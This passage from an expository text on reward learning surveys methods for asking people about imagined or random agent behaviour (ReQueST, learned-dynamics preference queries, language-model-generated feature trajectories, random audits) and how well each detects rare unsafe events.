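The proof makes strong assumptions. It requires that every action is either good or bad, that the person's answers follow a function from a known family, and that no action is so ambiguous that the person is close to guessing. The environment must also have a simple mathematical form. Kong and Yang left tests with deep neural networks to future work.

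An agent can satisfy the guarantee without ever finding rare events. Suppose a harmful action would occur in one episode in a million. Because the reward for each action is only 0 or 1, a disaster counts no more than any other bad action, and missing this one lowers the average return by about a millionth. An agent that is allowed to fall short by 0.01 therefore need never learn about it. Tightening the allowance to a millionth would not raise the bound on questions, but it would require about 100 million times as many episodes of exploration, because the main term in that requirement grows with the inverse square of the allowance.

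The bound doesn't help with the single bad state among 1,024 either. The learner can still be wrong about any state after asking about all the others, so $d$ is about as large as the number of states.

### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

Exploration finds dangerous states by visiting them, which is unacceptable if the danger is real. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead ask about behaviour that a program has imagined. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the environment works, using recordings of random behaviour. It then searches for a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

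$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J$ is an acquisition function, $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. ReQueST uses four acquisition functions in turn:

- **Highest uncertainty** produces behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees.
- **Highest predicted reward** produces what the reward model considers ideal, which exposes behaviour it overrates.
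- **Lowest predicted reward** produces behaviour the reward model considers unsafe, so that the person can confirm or correct it.
- **Greatest novelty** produces behaviour far from anything the person has labelled, which helps while the uncertainty estimates are still poor.

The second function addresses confident mistakes directly, because it doesn't require the models to disagree. A person shown an imagined spoon behind the patient's head could correct the feeding robot before it moved.

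Reddy and colleagues tested this on a square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training the agent started at the lower left, so it rarely came near the trap, but in the final test it started at the upper right. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two methods that used only questions about real behaviour did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better than both in a racing game with camera images.

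Being able to ask about any place on the map seems to have mattered more here than the four acquisition functions. The reward model still learned when the experimenters asked about random positions across the whole map, though more slowly than with ReQueST. In the racing game, the acquisition functions made a larger difference.

The best value of $\lambda$ depended on the task. On the map, the learner had to generate positions that the agent could not easily reach, so the experimenters set $\lambda$ to zero. In the racing game, strictly realistic trajectories worked best. Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult for rare events. A model trained on CoinRun levels with the coin always on the right would assign a very low probability to a coin on the left, so a high $\lambda$ would rule out the one question that separates the two goals. A low $\lambda$ would allow that question but also many images that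 make no sense to a person.

All the answers came from simulated users, which can label even a nonsensical image correctly if a formula defines the answer. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Reddy and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that models of complicated visual environments can be hard to obtain. On the map, a state was a pair of coordinates, so a program could generate the trap without having seen it, but a model trained on recordings in which nothing breaks is unlikely to produce a convincing broken cup. Collecting recordings for the model may also take the agent into unsafe states. They reply that designers can reuse one model for many tasks, or train it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

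Labelling every step also takes a lot of work. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) instead ask people to compare whole imagined trajectories. The robot already has these trajectories because it plans by simulating many possible sequences of actions and improving them over several rounds. The learner also keeps some from the early rounds, because those from the last round may be too similar to compare. This reduces the person's work, but the questions still come from the learned model, so they have the same gaps.

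### Imagined trajectories without an environment model

A more recent method doesn't need recordings. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have two language models discuss a task and write a short list of features that people might care about. For pandemic rules, these could be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The language models also estimate the range of each feature. An imagined trajectory is a list of feature totals drawn at random from these ranges. The learner considers pairs that differ in at most two features and selects the one it is most uncertain about. It learns a weight for each feature from the person's answers.

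This makes extreme outcomes easy to ask about. If the guessed range for critical cases runs from 0 to 10% of the population, half of the imagined trajectories exceed 5%, even if real policies would almost never produce that many cases. Many of the imagined combinations of feature values may be impossible, but an answer about them can still show how much one feature matters compared with another.

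The experimenters tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. With simulated answers, it needed no more comparisons than learning from real trajectories, and often fewer. In most cases it also ranked trajectories more accurately than reward functions that a language model wrote directly. The method depends on the list of chosen features, since drawing trajectories from the raw observations instead worked much worse.

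That list also limits what the method can find. If neither language model proposes signed contracts as a feature, no imagined trajectory will include one, and the learner gets no evidence that a feature is missing. Because the reward is a weighted sum, it also can't represent that people mind losing the last free hospital bed far more than losing the first.

The results are weaker evidence about how agents would behave than about how well the learned rewards rank trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared how the learned and true rewards ranked 500 real trajectories, but they didn't train agents on the learned rewards because this takes too much computing. Tien and colleagues' reward models also ranked recorded behaviour well, but failed when agents trained on them. The simulated teacher judged imagined trajectories with a formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had fitted to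 the same 500 trajectories they used for the test. They have not yet tested whether people can judge imagined trajectories sensibly.

### A share of random questions as a check

A learner can also choose some of its questions at random. This catches common but unsuspected mistakes, as long as the questions are about the agent's current behaviour and ask for ratings, since a comparison can miss a mistake that both clips share. The feeding robot failed in about 40% of its attempts, so a person who watched ten random attempts would have had about a 0.6% chance of seeing no failure. Random questions about the original recordings would not have helped, because the reward model already predicted almost 98% of those comparisons correctly.

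Rating random clips is a weak check for rare events. Suppose a learner can ask 1,000 questions and uses 100 of them to have a person rate random clips. If one clip in 1,000 shows the event, the chance that any of the 100 shows it is only about 10%. If the person finds nothing wrong in the 100 clips, we can be 95% confident that unacceptable clips make up less than about 3% of the learner's behaviour. An agent that produces thousands of clips a day could stay within that limit and still cause dozens of accidents a day.

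If an event appears in one clip in a million, a person would have to watch about three million random clips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At two seconds per clip, that is almost 1,700 hours. Showing only the clips that some detector flags would shorten this, but the person would not see any events the detector misses.
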